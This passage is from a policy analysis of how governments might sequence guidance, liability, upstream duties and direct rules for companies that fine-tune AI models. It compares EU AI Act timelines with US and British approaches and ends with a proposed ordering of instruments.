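The upstream duties can be introduced before guidance has failed, which fits the exception for irreversible harm. Direct rules come last because they could burden many harmless modifiers. Williams and colleagues would apply them to a narrow group first and expand that group only if necessary. Liability has no separate step because existing law already applies to modifiers.

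Registration would show regulators who is modifying models, but it is a direct rule. A government that saves all direct rules for last therefore has to decide whether it needs them without knowing who the modifiers are. It could avoid this by first requiring registration only from companies that sell modified versions of the most capable models.

### What evidence should trigger the next step

Williams and colleagues don't specify how much harm would justify rules for modifiers or who should count it. Waiting for harm that investigators can trace to a modification could take a long time. Suppose modified models cause 20 serious injuries a year, investigators can trace one in ten, and the government acts after five traced cases. It will wait two and a half years, during which 50 injuries will occur. If legislation takes another three years, 60 more will occur before the law takes effect.

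This might still be acceptable for harms that are minor and easy to compensate. It is a poor plan for a biological attack, because the first traced case could be the catastrophe the rules were supposed to prevent. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI makes a similar point about enforcement in an interview with Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, warning against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred. But governments already have enough evidence to act on sexual deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues counted more than 34,000 models of real people on one site in 2024.

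Governments can also measure risk before anyone gets hurt. To decide whether guidance has failed, a regulator could test a random sample of the modified models that companies sell. With a sample of about 400, it could estimate the share with weakened safeguards to within roughly five percentage points. At one hour each, the tests would take one person about ten weeks, though getting access to the models might take longer. The regulator would need to run the same survey before publishing its guidance, to provide a baseline. Clist and colleagues found that missing baselines often prevented people from judging whether a programme had worked.

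Upstream duties and direct rules need not wait until someone is harmed. The main signal for introducing upstream duties should be what the original model can do after hostile fine-tuning. The signal for direct rules could be a modified model that exceeds the limits in the original developer's safety assessment, or evidence that hosts and developers can't contain a common kind of dangerous modification.

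Someone also has to collect this evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two channels that the AI Office has opened besides its complaints channel for downstream companies. One lets people who work with AI providers report violations confidentially. The other lets the public complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. The medical company's chatbot is in neither group, so a complaint about it would normally go to a national authority.

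Many of those authorities were not ready. 高 cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. 高 also reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. If officials depend on a blog post to learn about an incident at a large American company, they are unlikely to hear about one at a small modifier.

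Food law offers a way to make tracing easier. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied a product and which business bought it, a rule that Williams and colleagues describe as "one step back – one step forward". Companies that sell modified models could keep similar records so that investigators could trace a model to its original. The rule wouldn't help with anonymous uploads, so hosts would still have to record where those models came from.

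### The European Union passed the law first

The EU didn't wait for guidance to fail. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its parts have applied in stages:

| Date | What started or is due to start | What remained uncovered for modified models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight bans on harmful uses of AI | The bans did not specifically cover sexual deepfakes for another 22 months |
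| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, just after the Code of Practice and the guidelines came out | The Commission couldn't enforce the duties for a year, and nearly all modifiers were exempt |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties | Nearly all modifiers were still exempt |
| December 2026 | The nudification ban and the new product liability rules | Older products stay under the old liability rules, and many countries are late with the new ones |
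| December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as software for sorting job applications | These duties come 16 months later than first planned |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | These duties come 12 months later than first planned |

The EU used voluntary measures alongside the law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the AI Pact, which invites companies to comply voluntarily with the Act's main duties. The year between the start of the duties and their enforcement also resembled Gunningham and Sinclair's idea of holding back penalties, except that the penalties took effect on a fixed date, whether or not companies had complied.

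The gap for small modifiers has no end date, because a company below the one-third compute threshold will still not become the provider of a general-purpose model in 2027 or 2028 unless the Commission changes its guidelines. The gap for sexual deepfakes was shorter, and other laws covered part of it. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images linked to its Grok tool appeared on the platform. That law is useful against a large platform but not against someone who runs a modified model at home.

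The EU postponed the high-risk duties because it had set their start date before the necessary standards and authorities existed. The Digital Omnibus acknowledges that delays to both made compliance more burdensome than expected. The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out, so the delay mainly affects companies that turn models into products, including some that modify them.

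It lasts even longer for products already on sale. If the first unit of a high-risk system reaches the market before the relevant date, the provider can generally keep selling it without taking on the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change. The medical company could start selling its chatbot in December 2026 and remain exempt well after August 2028. But a significant design change would end the exemption. If retraining the model to restore its refusals counted as such a change, the company would have a reason to leave them weakened. Medical device law and liability could still give it reasons to repair the chatbot.

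### The United States started with promises

The American sequence looks more like escalation. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed the narrower SB 53 a year later, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. In 2026, members of Congress circulated several federal drafts, none of which is known to have become law by early December.

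No one appears to have set a benchmark for moving from one step to the next. The state laws came from separate legislatures with their own politics. In 2026 the federal government returned to voluntary measures, with an unpublished testing framework and an accord with six large companies. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, which at least mentions modifiers, remained unfinished.

Nearly three and a half years after the first commitments, neither federal law nor SB 53 requires a company like the medical firm to retest a model it has fine-tuned, though ordinary liability law has applied throughout. The United States moved faster than the EU on one part of the deepfake problem with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The act doesn't prohibit sharing models that generate such images.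 A federal override of state laws could widen these gaps.

### Britain put international principles before a bill

In July 2024, the British government announced plans to regulate developers of the most powerful AI models, and in March 2025 Williams and colleagues still expected a bill. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he later indicated that such international principles should come before a British bill.

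Britain has at least partly taken the first step that Williams and colleagues recommend, since its voluntary cybersecurity code treats people who adapt models as developers. But more than two years after the announcement, Britain has no general safety duties for developers of powerful models, which also holds up the later steps. Williams and colleagues' proposed three-question test for modifiers would stop at its first question in Britain, because the law doesn't yet regulate the original model.

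The Crime and Policing Bill took a quicker route by creating an offence for one specific harm, child sexual abuse images. Still, no British AI law requires the medical company to retest its chatbot, and an injured patient would have to rely on negligence or a product liability law from 1987. If the company also sells in the EU, it has to follow EU rules there.

International principles could eventually help, because a national law can't stop people from downloading a modified model abroad. But a small firm couldn't work out what to test from a general agreement on human control. Britain could publish a specific test while it negotiates, without waiting for Parliament.

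### Arguments for acting early or late

Early guidance may give a government an excuse to put off a law. Gunningham and Sinclair observe that policymakers often hesitate to use stricter measures for fear of offending business. They criticise an Australian climate policy for relying entirely on voluntary measures with no enforcement behind them. It is hard to show that guidance causes delay, however, because a government that publishes guidance may never have wanted a law. One protection against delay is to announce a review date and a benchmark along with the guidance, so that the government would have to explain why if it then did nothing.

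Political pressure can also stop escalation after a law exists. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the law is enforced for years. By early December, four months into enforcement, the AI Office was still preparing its first formal cases. This may simply reflect careful preparation by a small team, which in July had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

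Acting early can also lock a bad threshold into law. The EU chose its one-third rule when officials had little experience with modified models, and the rule misses the cheapest and most dangerous changes. Companies that prepared for the high-risk duties due in August 2026 also spent money earlier than they had to, because the duties were postponed. These are good reasons to put numbers and technical tests in guidelines, which are easier to revise than laws. But the Commission hasn't yet revised the one-third rule, so putting a rule in guidelines doesn't guarantee that it will be updated.

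Changing an existing law can nevertheless be much faster than passing a new one. The Digital Omnibus, which added the nudification ban, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the AI Act. A government with no AI law has nothing to amend when a new danger appears. Clist and colleagues suggest running pilots or giving measures an expiry date, with a formal evaluation before any extension. For example, a legislature could introduce a three-year requirement to retest models after fine-tuning and let it expire if the tests found few problems.

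Liability law also develops slowly, although it is sometimes presented as the instrument to rely on while other laws develop. Courts can rule only on the cases people bring, and companies often settle. The new Product Liability Directive took more than four years from proposal to application, and each year of delay left another year's products under the old rules. A government that wants liability to play a large part should start the reform early, even if the first judgments are years away.

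### A possible order

The order below combines these arguments, but none of these researchers or governments has proposed it. The first three instruments can start at the same time. A purpose ban can follow as soon as there is good evidence of a specific harm, and broader duties for modifiers come last.

| Instrument | Precondition | Signal for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance that includes a short safety test | A test that small firms can afford, and a survey of modified models before publication | After two years, many commercial modifiers still don't test, or a new survey finds no improvement |
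| Clearer liability | Rules on who must keep and disclose test records | Victims win in court but can't collect, which would justify compulsory insurance or a compensation fund |
| Duties on developers of the most capable models, before release | Independent evaluators who can repeat hostile fine-tuning tests | Modified versions exceed the limits in the developer's safety assessment |
| A ban on a harmful purpose | Good evidence of the harm, and a definition that excludes lawful uses | Banned tools keep circulating, which would justify stronger duties on hosts and model-sharing sites |
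| Registration and retesting for selected modifiers | Regulated original models, and an authority with enough staff to check | Registered modifiers ignore the duties, or their tests reveal dangers that need a full safety case |
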